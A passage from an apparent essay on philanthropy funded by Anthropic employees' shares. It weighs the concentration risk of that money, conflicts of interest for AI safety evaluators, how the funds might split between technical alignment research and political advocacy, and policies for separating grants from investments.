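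Anthropic's case differs from FTX's. FTX gave away its customers' money, which is why its creditors could pursue the recipients. Anthropic's donors own their shares, so a charity that sells donated shares can keep the proceeds whatever happens to the company later. Anthropic also has real revenue and publishes accounts. FTX's Future Fund depended on one man, whereas thousands of Anthropic employees can each decide where to give.

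Nearly all of the thousands of donors hold the same stock, which reduces the protection that having so many would otherwise give. If Anthropic's shares crash, the founders, the employees, the matching programme and the Public Benefit Fund will all have less to give at the same time. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. By that reasoning, a group with 50 donors from one company is still relying on something close to a single funder.

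In spring 2026 an Anthropic employee warned people not to make career decisions that depended on an IPO that might never happen. The IPO did happen, but it is still risky to rely on the size and timing of the gifts. Suppose a donor promises a laboratory shares worth $5 million, and the laboratory hires ten people, planning to pay them $250,000 a year each for two years. If the shares fall by 40% before the laboratory can sell them, the money will last a little over 14 months. The laboratory can avoid this by selling the shares before it hires anyone, but then the work starts later.

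### Whether safety groups can take the money

People who want more independent donors argue, for example, that METR, which tests leading AI companies' models, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation and remain a credible judge of OpenAI. The foundation appoints OpenAI's board and owns about a quarter of the company, so a damning report on an OpenAI model could cost the foundation billions of dollars.

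The conflict is weaker for some kinds of AI money than others. Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund, and its board decides whether to enlarge it. In the matching programme, the company provides shares but employees pick the charity. An employee who has left the company and sold her stock has no financial stake in it, though she may still feel loyal to former colleagues.

Some critics worry more about what the new donors will believe. In a discussion of the expected flotation in spring 2026, one opponent of the AI industry listed three assumptions he thought Anthropic's staff shared: that enough money and talent can solve alignment within a few years, that building more powerful models helps to solve it, and that technical research reduces the danger more than regulation or public pressure does. A donor who accepts all three has little reason to fund a campaign to stop AI development. The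 critic feared that the new donors would pay for large numbers of technical researchers, whose work would reassure legislators while the companies kept racing, and that groups calling for a halt would be sidelined.

The writer he was answering agreed that most of the money would probably go to technical research and that political advocacy was already short of funds. But she thought alignment research was worth funding even if nobody can be sure the problem is solvable. She wanted independent donors to move their own money to 501(c)(4) groups that lobby.

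Whether that would work depends on how much independent money there is. Suppose independent donors give $1 billion, half to technical research and half to policy and advocacy, and Anthropic's donors add $500 million, all for technical research. The independent donors can move their technical money to policy, so that policy gets $1 billion and technical research still gets $500 million. If Anthropic's donors add $3 billion instead, technical research will get at least three-quarters of the total whatever the independent donors do. In practice, the limits on what foundations may give to lobbying groups would leave even less room to rebalance.

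However, some donors with AI shares still fund the industry's opponents. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, and both helped pay for the 2026 grant to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to pause AI development. Their example is weaker evidence about employees, who would be paying for a campaign against their own jobs and their friends' work.

Existing funders have tried to separate their grants from their investments. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving set out a policy of donating its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

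The separation isn't quite complete, because Coefficient also funds malaria work. If the charity's shares rise by $50 million, Coefficient can give it less and spend the difference elsewhere. This incentive is weak, and no individual gets richer from it. The policy also covers only Coefficient's and Good Ventures' own investments, which is a more serious limit. Coefficient is expanding its advice to other major philanthropists, some of whom may hold large stakes in AI companies.

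Personal ties to Anthropic are harder to give up than shares in it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The Trump White House has attacked the company's links to effective altruism. After Anthropic announced its fund, Bradley Olson reports, the former White House official Taylor Budowich circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, compared how bad it is for an adult to die with how bad it is for an infant to die. A policy group that takes money from Anthropic's staff can expect similar attacks, even if no donor tries to influence its work.

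Such a group could accept a limited amount of the money, as many groups already do with Good Ventures. If it capped company-linked gifts at a fifth of its budget, each dollar from an independent donor would let it accept another 25 cents from Anthropic's staff.
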